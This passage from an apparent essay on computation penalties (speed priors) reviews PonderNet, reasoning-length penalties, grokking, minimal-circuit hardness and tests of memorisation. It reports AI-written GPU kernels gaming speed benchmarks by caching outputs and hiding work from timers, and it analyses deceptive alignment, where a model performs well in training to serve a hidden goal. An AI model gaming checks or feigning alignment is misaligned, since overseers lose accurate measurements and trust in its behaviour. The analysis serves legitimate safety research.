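Suppose the halting probabilities at the first three steps are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The network halts at step 1 with probability 0.2, at step 2 with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and at step 3 with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. If step 3 is the last one allowed, the remaining 0.04 also goes to step 3, and the network runs for 2.2 steps on average.

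In use, the network draws at random after each step to decide whether to halt, and returns its current answer when it does. Training involves no random draws. It computes the answers at all steps up to a maximum $N$ and averages their errors, weighted by $p_n$. Gradient descent can then adjust the halting probabilities along with everything else. The full training loss is

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n\,\ell(y,\hat{y}_n) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,g).$$

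Here $\ell$ measures the error of each answer, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the second term. The geometric distribution $g$ describes the halting time when the chance of halting is $\lambda_p$ at every step, and its mean is $1/\lambda_p$. The relative entropy $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,g) = \sum p_n \ln(p_n/g_n)$ is zero only when $p = g$, so the second term pulls the halting distribution $p$ towards $g$.

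We can rewrite this term to compare it with the penalties in earlier sections. Apart from a constant that comes from stopping at $N$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,g) = (\bar{n}-1)\ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda_p} + \ln\frac{1}{\lambda_p} - H(p),$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the mean number of steps and $H(p)$ is the entropy of the halting time, which is larger when the halting time is more uncertain. PonderNet therefore charges a fixed amount per average step, as a linear average-case penalty does, and gives some of it back for keeping the halting time uncertain. Banino and colleagues argue that simply minimising the number of steps is not necessarily a good aim. They want the network to try different halting times, and the entropy term encourages that.

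They tested the method on parity. Each input had 64 elements, of which a random number were 1 or −1 and the rest were 0, and the network had to decide whether the number of 1s was odd. There are about $3 \times 10^{30}$ such inputs, far too many to store in a table. With $\lambda_p$ = 0.1, which corresponds to a prior mean of ten steps, the network solved the task and settled at about three steps.

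In a harder test, the networks were trained on inputs with up to 48 non-zero elements and tested on inputs with 49 to 96. PonderNet's accuracy was almost perfect, and it increased its computation to about five steps. An older method, Adaptive Computation Time, did no better than chance. So a network penalised for computation can still learn a procedure that extends to longer problems. The penalty was very small, though. With $\beta$ = 0.01 and $\lambda_p$ = 0.1, each extra step added about 0.001 to the loss, compared with 0.69 for guessing the answer.

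The only setting that failed was $\lambda_p$ = 0.9, where the geometric distribution has a mean of 1.1 steps. Training probably never found a network that always halts at step 3 with the right answer. Step 3 has a probability of only 0.009 under this distribution, so errors there hardly influence the weights. The size of the penalty doesn't explain the failure, because a network that halted there with the right answer would have a loss of about 0.05, far below 0.69. A penalty can therefore prevent training from finding a program even if that program has the best score.

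The method also saved computation on bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks. PonderNet and a Universal Transformer with the older halting method both solved all 20, but PonderNet took 1,658 steps and the Universal Transformer took 10,161.

### Charging for reasoning tokens

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token takes another pass through the network, and the text stores intermediate results. Reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high rewards more likely, tends to lengthen this reasoning, so developers often include a length penalty in the reward.

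*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tests a simple version on Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights. The reward is

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - 0.005 \times \text{number of tokens},$$

where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. After 50 steps of training, the outputs were about 60% shorter, but accuracy had fallen on all four sets of arithmetic problems.

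| Problems | Mean tokens | Accuracy | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.4 → 29.4 | 53.9% → 35.6% | 34% |
| GSM-Hard | 97.3 → 39.5 | 15.3% → 8.1% | 47% |
| MultiArith | 41.3 → 17.7 | 97.8% → 83.9% | 14% |
| SVAMP | 40.1 → 16.6 | 64.3% → 54.3% | 16% |

The proportional loss was largest on GSM-Hard, which differs from the training data, and smallest on MultiArith and SVAMP, which overlap with data from an earlier training stage.

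The reward formula accounts for the decline. At this rate, 200 tokens cost as much as a wrong answer. On GSM8K, the mean reward was 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 before training and 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209 afterwards, so it rose even though accuracy fell by a third. On GSM-Hard, it was about −0.33 before training. A model that wrote almost nothing and got every problem wrong would have scored close to zero, so on hard problems this reward favours giving up. (The calculation leaves out a separate term that keeps the model close to its starting point.)

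This result comes from one small model, which the paper used as a baseline for a rival method, so a better-tuned penalty might do less damage. Several methods reduce the penalty on hard problems. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the Adaptive Length Penalty of 2025, which estimates difficulty from the share of sampled answers that are correct. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) penalises only tokens close to the maximum length. It applies the full penalty to wrong answers but multiplies the penalty on correct answers by the solve rate, so if a quarter of the attempts at a problem succeed, a long correct answer gets a quarter of the usual penalty.

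Other methods set a target length. L1, also from 2025, puts an instruction such as "Think for n tokens" in the prompt and builds the penalty into the reward. ShorterBetter uses the length of the shortest correct answer in a group of samples as the target. *APR* (2026) warns that penalties on the length of a whole response don't distinguish redundant steps from necessary ones, so they may remove both.

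Shortening a model's reasoning does not always reduce its accuracy. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared several length-control methods on three models, using four mathematical and two programming benchmarks, and found that accuracy was highest at an intermediate length. With longer outputs, the most frequent answer was correct on more problems, but individual answers varied more, so a single sample could become less reliable.

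*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) finds that response length matters mainly for questions the model answers correctly more than 25% and up to 75% of the time. For these, accuracy peaks near the mean length of the correct responses. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) penalises only the words that mark overthinking. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, this cut response length by an average of about 9% over five benchmarks, and mean accuracy rose from 48.5% to 50.7%. In a compressed version of that model, length fell by about 23% and accuracy rose slightly.

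### Whether shorter reasoning means more recall

A model can shorten its reasoning by leaving out repetition, by doing more of the calculation inside the network, or by recalling an answer instead of working it out. Length and accuracy alone don't show which happened. In the Llama experiment, we would expect recall to produce the smaller losses seen on familiar problems, but MultiArith and SVAMP also needed fewer tokens from the start. GSM-Hard consists of GSM8K problems with larger numbers, so a model that has lost its scratchpad would do worse on it even if it never recalled an answer.

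A penalty on tokens still allows a network to recall stored answers. The number of weights is fixed before this training begins, and every pass uses them whether or not they store answers. Storing an answer in the weights therefore doesn't increase the penalty, just as filling a blank cell in a table doesn't increase a penalty on time alone. The size of the network limits how much it can store.

Penalties that rise with the solve rate penalise computation most heavily on easy problems. If those problems are also common, an average-case penalty most strongly favours storing their answers. Storing answers may do little harm when the same problems recur, but it could leave the model with a poor method for unfamiliar problems of the same kind.

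### Computation that a token charge misses

A token penalty also doesn't reflect how much computation each token takes. Ten tokens get the same penalty whether they come from a network with a billion weights or one with a hundred billion. Within one network, the penalty doesn't depend on what the layers compute. It also leaves out the passes in which the model reads the question, although the model can begin working on the answer during those passes.

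Some designs add computation that produces no text. *Learning to Ponder* (2025) describes FR-PONDER, in which a small controller reads the model's hidden state (the numbers passed between layers) and decides whether to keep refining it. The refinement can run for several steps between tokens. A penalty would cover this computation if it counted those steps, rather than tokens. The same is true of looped models, which run some of their layers repeatedly.

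Even without such a design, a better network may need less written reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) found that a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. As pretraining improves, a penalty on written tokens is therefore likely to miss more of the computation.

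### The double descent dispute

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger argues that double descent counts against speed priors. As a network grows, its error on new inputs rises to a peak and then falls again. The peak is at the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network first fits the training data exactly. Larger networks need more computation, so the fastest network that fits the data is the smallest one that does, which is at the peak. Colognese notes the same risk for the proposal to enlarge a network until it performs well.

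A linear formula shows how such a peak can arise. Suppose we fit 100 noisy examples with a formula of $p$ coefficients, one for each of $p$ independent, normally distributed inputs. When several formulas fit exactly, we choose the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The noise adds an expected error, in multiples of the noise variance, of $p/(99-p)$ for $p$ below 99 and $100/(p-101)$ for $p$ above 101.

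| Coefficients | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra error from noise | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 100 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

With 100 coefficients, exactly one formula fits, and its coefficients often have to be very large to reproduce the noise. With 1,000, the formula can spread the noise over many small coefficients. If the examples contain no noise, this part of the error disappears at every size. The table leaves out the error from any part of the real pattern that the formula misses, and that error can be large when there are many coefficients.

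The peak is consistent with the Occam bound from the previous section, because a network at the interpolation threshold is small compared with other networks but its description is still long relative to its data. At 32 bits each, 100 coefficients take 3,200 bits, which is far too many for a guarantee from 100 examples.

A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that double descent experiments vary the width of a network, meaning the number of units in each layer, and that networks of the same depth run at about the same speed. Whether this is right depends on the machine. A network with ten layers of 100 units has about 100,000 weights, and one with ten layers of 1,000 units has about ten million. A processor that does one multiplication at a time takes 100 times as long to run the wider network. If all the units in a layer work in parallel, both networks take ten rounds. (Adding up more inputs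 takes a few more layers of gates, about ten instead of seven for each layer of the network.)

Hubinger defends the speed prior in a similar way. Research on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, finds that models with a wide range of width-to-depth ratios perform equally well. A penalty on depth could therefore be compatible with good performance. He accepts that this gives up about half of the possible speed priors, including those based on circuit size. But performing well over a wide range of depths doesn't mean performing well at any depth. A network with very few layers may only be able to carry out a long calculation by storing results.

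Reasoning models allow a more direct test, because researchers can vary the running time without changing the number of weights. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* finds that accuracy peaks at an intermediate reasoning length, which suggests that moderate pressure on running time can improve accuracy, while strong pressure reduces it. This supports the commenter's view that evidence about width isn't enough to predict the effect of a penalty on time. But the experiments compare reasoning lengths in trained language models. They don't test the fastest network that fits a dataset, so they don't show that it would generalise well.

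### Why we can't find the smallest circuit

The interpolation threshold is the smallest network size at which training finds a fit to the data. A much smaller network with exactly the right weights might also fit, and the theoretical arguments about minimal circuits concern programs of that kind. To compare such programs with trained networks, we would need a way to find the smallest network that fits.

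*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* defines two versions of the problem. In the Minimum Circuit Size Problem, we receive a number $s$ and a complete table of a function's answers, and have to decide whether some circuit of at most $s$ gates computes the table. In the partial version, which is closer to training, we receive only some inputs with their answers, and the circuit may return anything on the others.

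Trying every circuit is infeasible even for small tasks. There are up to about $2^{7,040}$ descriptions as long as that of our 320-gate multiplier. A practical method would have to avoid most of this search.

There is strong evidence that no fast method exists for the partial version. Hirahara proved this version NP-hard under randomised reductions, as *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (Carmosino, Dang and Jackman) recounts. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed proof of a "yes". A fast algorithm for the partial version would therefore give fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, including thousands for which nobody has found one.

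Nobody knows whether the version with a complete table is also NP-hard. Carmosino and colleagues explain that a proof by the usual kind of reduction would settle other major open questions in complexity theory, which suggests that finding one will be difficult. Still, if strong pseudorandom generators exist, as most cryptographers assume, no polynomial-time algorithm solves the problem. In *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle*, Ilango (2023) also gives evidence that the problem is NP-hard, by proving NP-hardness for a variant in which programs can consult a shared random function.

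Ilango had already shown in 2020 that the partial version is hard if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This hypothesis states that 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical conditions, takes time exponential in the number of variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a faster algorithm, so Ilango's argument no longer shows that the problem is hard. Hirahara's theorem doesn't use the hypothesis, so it still holds.

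Carmosino and colleagues had hoped to extend Ilango's argument to complete tables, but that plan now needs a different premise. One candidate is an older, weaker hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many lower bounds based on the refuted hypothesis still hold under this weaker one, with slightly smaller exponents.

All of this evidence is conditional, because nobody has proved that NP contains any problem without a fast algorithm. That question, P versus NP, was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). The results also concern the hardest cases as inputs grow, so they don't rule out finding the smallest circuit for a particular small dataset. They are about circuits of logic gates, and networks with real-valued weights are a related but different case.

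Minimising the length of a program within a time limit presents a similar difficulty. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* notes that if secure one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a program of a given length prints a given string within a given time. Dropping the requirement to find the smallest program may not remove the difficulty. Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) show, under assumptions from cryptography and proof complexity, that a form of learning is NP-hard even if the learner doesn't have to return a small circuit.

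Gradient descent adjusts a network's starting weights to improve the score, but it isn't guaranteed to find the program with the lowest penalty. Even if a break-even calculation shows that an algorithm has a lower penalty than a table, training may still produce the table if it is easier to reach. Training may also produce an algorithm when the calculation favours a table.

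## Testing whether a trained model holds a table or an algorithm

We can test whether a trained model holds a table or an algorithm by running it on new inputs of the same kind or on longer inputs, changing the amount of training data, or tracing the calculation inside the network.

### New inputs of the same kind

The simplest test holds some inputs out of training and checks the network on them. If there are far more possible inputs than training examples, good performance on the held-out inputs rules out a plain table. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) applied this test to transformers trained to imitate 19 automata, machines that read one symbol at a time and change state by a fixed rule. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes all its input symbols at once, and each layer lets every position use information from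 earlier positions.

The inputs were random sequences of 100 symbols, and the network had to give the automaton's state after each symbol. Even with a two-symbol alphabet, there are about $10^{30}$ such sequences, and training used at most a million. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was right more than 99% of the time on new sequences, so the network can't have been looking up whole sequences.

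The networks also weren't following the automaton step by step, because they had between 1 and 16 layers, too few to use one for each symbol. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the length of the sequence, and they prove that every automaton has one. Each symbol acts as a rule that maps any state to the next. One layer can combine the rules for two neighbouring symbols into a rule for both steps, the next layer can combine those into rules for four steps, and seven layers can cover 128 symbols.

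Some automata have even shallower shortcuts. To tell whether the number of 1s so far is odd, a transformer can count them in one layer and then convert the count to "odd" or "even". In Liu and colleagues' construction, the network memorises the conversion for each possible count, much like a lookup table with about 100 entries.

Training may leave some of those entries blank. A random sequence of 100 bits has more than 75 1s only about once in 11 million, so such a count will probably never appear in training or in a test on sequences of the same kind. Liu and colleagues trained on sequences with an even proportion of 1s and 0s, and accuracy fell when they changed that proportion. The errors came from sequences with unusual counts, as we would expect from an incomplete table.

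### Longer inputs

On sequences longer than those in training, the transformers' accuracy dropped sharply. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and carries its state forward, made no errors. Part of the transformers' difficulty is that they label each position with its number, and longer sequences contain unfamiliar labels. Liu and colleagues shifted the labels at random during training so that training covered all of them, which helped but still left many errors.

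They then trained a transformer to write down each state before working out the next, and biased its attention toward recent symbols. It kept perfect accuracy on longer sequences. The same type of network can therefore learn either a shortcut or a step-by-step method, and testing on longer sequences can distinguish them even when both do well on ordinary new inputs.

Failing the test doesn't prove that a network holds a table. A network that combines rules correctly in seven rounds is running an algorithm, but it fails on inputs longer than 128 symbols. Passing is also limited evidence, because a network that succeeds at twice the training length may fail at ten times the training length.

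### Changing the amount of training data

A table grows with every new example while an algorithm doesn't, so changing the number of examples can show which one training favours. The best-studied case is modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number. With 113 as the divisor, there are 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. In 2021, Power and colleagues trained networks on some of the cases in small arithmetic tasks like this one. The networks first memorised those cases and did badly on the rest, then much later in training suddenly got the rest right too. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

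*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes grokking to the size of the weights. Networks usually train with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. The main training objective rewards confident right answers, which require larger weights. Together, they favour the solution that reaches a given confidence with smaller weights. In this account, the network quickly learns to memorise, but every extra example it memorises requires larger weights. The algorithm takes longer to learn, but the size of the weights it needs doesn't depend on the number of examples. With enough data, training therefore gradually replaces the table with the algorithm.

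Researchers tested this by measuring memorisation and the algorithm separately. They trained some networks on random answers, which have no rule to learn, and others on so much data that the known algorithm accounted for over 95% of their output. At a given level of confidence, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while the others needed weights of the same size for every dataset. Results varied a lot between runs, and a few memorising networks needed smaller weights than the algorithm does.

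These measurements imply a number of examples at which a table and the algorithm need equally large weights. Below that number, training should favour a table, even in a network that already has the algorithm. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs until the networks made no errors, then continued training on only a small subset. If the subset was below a critical size, accuracy on the other pairs fell almost to zero, which they call ungrokking. Ungrokking is stronger evidence than grokking because the network had already found the algorithm, so a failure to find it can't explain the return to a table.

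The critical size was the same for every strength of weight decay tested. This makes sense because stronger weight decay multiplies the penalty on both solutions by the same factor. In a prior that trades running time against length, however, changing the exchange rate between the two moves the point at which the table and the algorithm are equally favoured.

Near the critical dataset size, a table and an algorithm should incur about the same penalty. Varma and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, or about 12% to 16% of the total. At least 6 of the 200 networks ended with intermediate accuracy, which suggests that they combined a table with an algorithm.

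The test is informative here because accuracy changes abruptly. On many tasks accuracy rises gradually as the data grow, and a table that copies the answer to the most similar example can produce the same pattern. More data doesn't always make generalisation faster. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) describes a dataset size at which generalisation is fastest.

### Are small weights the cause?

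Varma and colleagues accepted that their explanation was incomplete, because grokking can also happen without weight decay, though usually more slowly. Later measurements partly support their explanation. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked 20 networks. In all 14 that generalised after a delay, the weights were smaller when the network generalised than when it had just memorised the data. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of the same width generalised at similar weight sizes. But at twice the best strength of weight decay, a simple network couldn't even memorise its training data.

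*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small weights cause the change by holding the overall size of the weights fixed throughout training, at values from 85% to 115% of the size at which grokking normally happens. The networks generalised at every size, but each increase of ten percentage points roughly doubled the time it took. Smaller weights therefore bring the change sooner, but the weights don't have to reach a particular size first. The relationship was different in networks that rescale their internal signals, where larger weights don't automatically give larger outputs.

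Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi raise a stronger objection in *When Data Falls Short* (2025). They took a network that had already learned addition modulo 113 and used its output probabilities to help train another network on addition modulo 107. Trained on only 20% of the pairs, the second network generalised even without weight decay, and its weights grew. Without the first network's probabilities, it didn't generalise within 30,000 steps.

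This shows that the weights don't have to shrink. But the first network's probabilities contain information about the general method that the bare answers lack, so the result may not apply to ordinary training. When networks were trained on 30% of the pairs without those probabilities, the ones with weight decay generalised and the ones without it did not within 15,000 steps.

The studies also differ on how much data is enough. Singh and colleagues put the threshold for ordinary training at about 25% of the pairs, but Varma and colleagues found that many of their networks eventually generalised with 12% to 16%, some after millions of passes through the data. A threshold measured in a short run can therefore be well above the break-even point.

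### Tracing the calculation

The most direct test is to look at how the network gets its answers. In an early success from 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that a network that had grokked modular addition represents numbers as angles on a circle, like positions on a clock face. It adds two numbers by adding their angles, and since a full turn leads back to the start, the result is the remainder. These angles would serve no purpose in a table of stored pairs.

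Researchers can check the whole calculation in a small enough network. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) fully verifies a transformer that adds whole numbers, including the rare cases that a random test might miss.

Large language models are much harder to trace, and they can mix the two kinds of solution. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates the sum, combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92". Another part detects that the numbers end in 6 and 9, and has memorised that such sums end in 5. Together, the two results give 95.

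This resembles the multiplication program that stored the products of single digits and calculated the rest. There are only 100 pairs of single digits, compared with 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100.

Lindsey and colleagues confirmed the role of the stored sum by changing it. In a list of references, the model had to give the year of volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959. It correctly gave 1995 (1959 + 36), but when they replaced the internal signal for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, it gave 1998. The signal for 6 + 9 was also active in a table of business costs and a series of astronomical measurements, so the model uses the same small addition table in many new problems.

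We can't find out whether a model holds a table or an algorithm by asking it. Claude's explanation of how it had added two numbers was the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens, but researchers found that it had used a different method.

The tracing method is limited too. It works on a simplified copy of the network, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, and it gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Other models may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by a method similar to the clock algorithm.

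We can also remove part of a network and see what the rest can still do. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. A memorised passage is very sensitive to certain changes in the weights, but these changes differ from passage to passage, so they seem to have little effect when averaged over many texts. The researchers used this low average effect to find the parts to remove.

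| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The model may have stored such sums, or exact calculation may depend on weights that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right, so a loss of accuracy after this kind of removal doesn't prove that the model used a table.

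### More computation with the same storage

Researchers can also add computation to a network without adding storage, and see which tasks improve. A looped transformer does this by running the same layers several times. *Tying the Loop* (2026) summarises two results from 2025, including Saunshi and colleagues' finding that on reasoning tasks, a few layers run repeatedly do nearly as well as an equally deep network whose layers are all separate. If the layers run four times, the looped network has a quarter as many weights.

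The other result comes from Ouro, a family of looped language models. Looping didn't increase how much they could memorise, which stayed at about two bits per weight. A model with 1.4 billion weights could therefore store about 2.8 billion bits, however many times its layers ran. Yet Ouro's model of that size performed as well as standard models with 4 billion weights.

How much extra loops help depends on the task. The Ouro paper, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), reports that they helped considerably with exam questions that need reasoning, but only slightly with those that mainly need knowledge. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) found a similar difference in a model with about 200 million weights. Looping improved the model's mathematics but did little for common-sense questions, and adding a separate memory narrowed that gap. If more loops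 improve a model's answers, it is probably calculating something, though it may still be using stored facts.

Extra loops don't ensure that a network learns a general algorithm. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) trained standard looped transformers on expressions with one or two levels of brackets, then tested them on deeper ones. On one task, accuracy fell from 100% at two levels to 10% at three and 5% at ten, although the networks were given the correct depth of each test expression. These networks were a baseline for the paper's own design, which does extend to longer inputs. *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) found that looping did improve accuracy in an artificial language on sequences longer than those in training.

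A loop of the network need not correspond to a step of the task. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) points out that each pass updates every position at once, so a looped transformer can learn shortcuts too. Saunshi and colleagues proved that a looped transformer can reproduce a given number of written reasoning steps in the same number of loops. But *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey, notes that their construction also adds positions to work in and makes the network wider. The survey suggests varying the number of loops and the working space separately to find out how much each contributes.

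### More storage with the same computation

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University, January 2026) adds storage instead. Its method, Engram, gives a language model a large table, which the model reads using the last two or three tokens as an address. The model reads the same number of entries however large the table is, as on a random-access machine. Each entry is a list of numbers for later layers to use, and the model can ignore entries that don't fit the context, so the table replaces only part of the calculation.

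Cheng and colleagues compared the table with another way to add storage. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, but runs only a few of them for each token. The others take up storage without adding computation. The researchers kept the total number of weights and the computation per token fixed, and varied how they divided the idle weights between experts and the table.

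The best share for the table was 20% to 25%. In a model with about 10 billion weights, this reduced the prediction error from 1.7248 to 1.7109. A share of about 60% was no better than having no table. Larger shares left the model with too few experts for tasks that depend on context.

In a model with 27 billion weights, the table raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4% on a broad set of exam questions and from 50.9% to 55.9% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains to the early layers no longer having to work out the meaning of common phrases. Without a table, a language model can need about six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales". With the table, the signals in layer 5 were most similar to those in layer 12 of the model without one.

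Because the table is a separate part, we can switch it off to see what it stores. With the table off, the model kept 29% of its score on a trivia test, but 93% on a reading test in which the text supplies the answers. These figures are approximate, since the model had never trained without its table. We can't run this test on an ordinary network, because its stored facts and calculations share the same weights.

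The best split depends on the limit on total weights. When Cheng and colleagues removed that limit and enlarged the table, the error continued to fall up to the largest size they tried, with no extra computation per token. A penalty on computation alone would therefore have favoured the largest table they tried.

### Kernels selected for speed

Unlike these experiments, automated kernel optimisation selects programs for speed. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. A language model writes many versions of a kernel, and a test program checks their answers and measures their running time.

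*CUDA-L1* (2025) describes kernels that appeared to get faster without doing the work. Some stored an output with the memory address of its input, and returned that output whenever a later input had the same address. Others made the task smaller or moved the work to a parallel queue that the timer didn't cover. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports apparent speed-ups of more than 1,000 times, and explains that a kernel could return a stored output after its first run and still pass the checks.

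*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 of roughly 4,060 submissions for some form of cheating. Of these, 67 stored the right outputs during the correctness check and returned them while the timer was running.

When the timer repeats the same input, a table with one answer is enough, and a program that does the calculation is unlikely to match its speed. A Kt penalty would almost certainly still favour the program, because a 1,000-fold speed-up offsets only about ten bits of extra code.

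Using a new input for every timed run would remove the advantage of storing the last output, but a program with access to the test cases could still memorise them. *CANN Bench* (2026) lists this as a separate way to cheat, and its defences include checking the output for each case.

Besides selection for speed, the model's limited ability probably contributed to these failures. *Kevin* (2025) found that a small language model often copied the reference program it was supposed to improve. If the model can't write a correct kernel of its own, copies are likely to be the only outputs that earn a reward, so training makes them more common. The developers switched to a more capable model, which could find real solutions more often.

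### What else training rewards

How easily training finds a solution also matters in ordinary networks. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on division modulo 113. The answers for half of the possible pairs amount to about 43,000 bits. Their networks could memorise about 0.785 bits per weight, so one with 55,000 weights should have room for all these answers. Yet somewhat larger networks learned the general rule without memorising the answers first.

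To explain this, Song and Ye measured how long networks of each size took to memorise random answers and how long they took to learn division. Larger networks did both faster, but memorisation time fell more steeply with size. Grokking began near the size at which the two times were equal. Across ten divisors, the predicted and observed sizes correlated at 0.988, though the observed sizes were typically about a third smaller than predicted. Networks above that size learned the table first, so stopping early would have left a table even though further training produced the algorithm.

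It is difficult to draw conclusions about speed priors from trained networks. In the modular addition experiments, the table and the algorithm used the same network and took the same amount of computation, so a penalty on computation couldn't have favoured either one. The relevant penalty was on weight size, which resembles description length because it increases with each memorised example. Varma and colleagues' results are good evidence for the break-even argument when each stored answer adds to the penalty, but they don't show what a penalty on time would do.

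Liu and colleagues' experiments come closer to limiting circuit depth, and the trained networks did find shallow solutions. But the training sequences were freshly generated, so storing earlier ones would rarely have improved the score. With a small, fixed training set, the same limit might have produced a lookup table.

The kernel experiments select for speed, but only among programs that a language model proposes, and those usually resemble programs people write. Fewer than 2% of the submissions to *SOL-ExecBench* were caught returning stored outputs, although that would have been an easy way to look faster.

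To test this directly, we would train the same network on the same fixed dataset with a range of penalties on computation, then test each trained model on longer inputs and trace how it calculates its answers. The PonderNet experiment on parity comes closest, but its penalty was very small and a lookup table was never a realistic alternative.

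## Using the penalty to rule out deceptive computation

AI safety researchers hope to use a penalty on computation to choose between two models that give the same answers in training for different reasons. One has the goal its developers intended. The other has a different goal and behaves well in training because it has worked out that this will serve its goal later.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the second case deceptive alignment if the system knows that its goal differs from ours and deliberately disempowers humans to achieve it. The two models give the same answers on the training inputs, so the prior has to distinguish them. The deceptive model needs some extra computation to get from its own goal to the conclusion that it should perform well, and a penalty on computation would count against it for that.

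### Storing a goal or working it out

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger explains why a simplicity prior might favour deception. A short program can combine a simple goal with a powerful search for ways to achieve it, and he thinks the shortest program for a complex enough task is likely to do this. Most simple goals aren't the intended one, but many of them still give the program a reason to perform well in training.

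The intended model is longer because it stores the intended goal, while the deceptive model stores a simpler goal and computes the rest. In this one respect, the intended model is more like a lookup table, so a penalty on computation time should favour it.

How strongly the penalty counts against a deceptive model depends on how fast it grows with the number of steps. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, and the intended goal takes 20 more bits to store than the deceptive model's simpler goal. The deceptive model spends another 100 steps working out that it should perform well. Kt penalises the logarithm of the number of steps, so it adds only 0.14 bits for the extra 100 and favours the deceptive model by almost 20 bits. A penalty of one bit per step would favour the model with the intended goal by 80 bits.

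### Christiano's question

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon", his word for a program with aims of its own that solves the problem only because doing so serves those aims. He suspected that it can't. If part of the circuit works out whether to solve the problem, and the answer is always yes, we can replace that part with a stored "yes". The new circuit is smaller and solves the problem equally well, and it no longer has a part that could make it stop doing so.

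His second version of the argument is that a daemon that solves the problem must contain gates that do the solving, so those gates alone should form a smaller circuit.

Neither version is a proof. Christiano's first difficulty was that nobody had precisely defined a daemon. The second was that a circuit can mix the two kinds of computation so thoroughly that no efficient procedure could separate them. The smaller circuit might still exist, but a proof couldn't rely on building it efficiently. There are also trivial exceptions, such as a circuit that must reproduce lies in order to predict what a liar will say.

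Demski made a related argument about programs in *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* (2018), using a Kt penalty. As in our earlier example of the 40-bit number, trying every possibility adds about as much to Kt as storing the result, so a program that searches for the result has no more weight than one that stores it. To cover cleverer searches, Demski assumed that any knowledge that speeds up a search takes as many bits to store as it saves.

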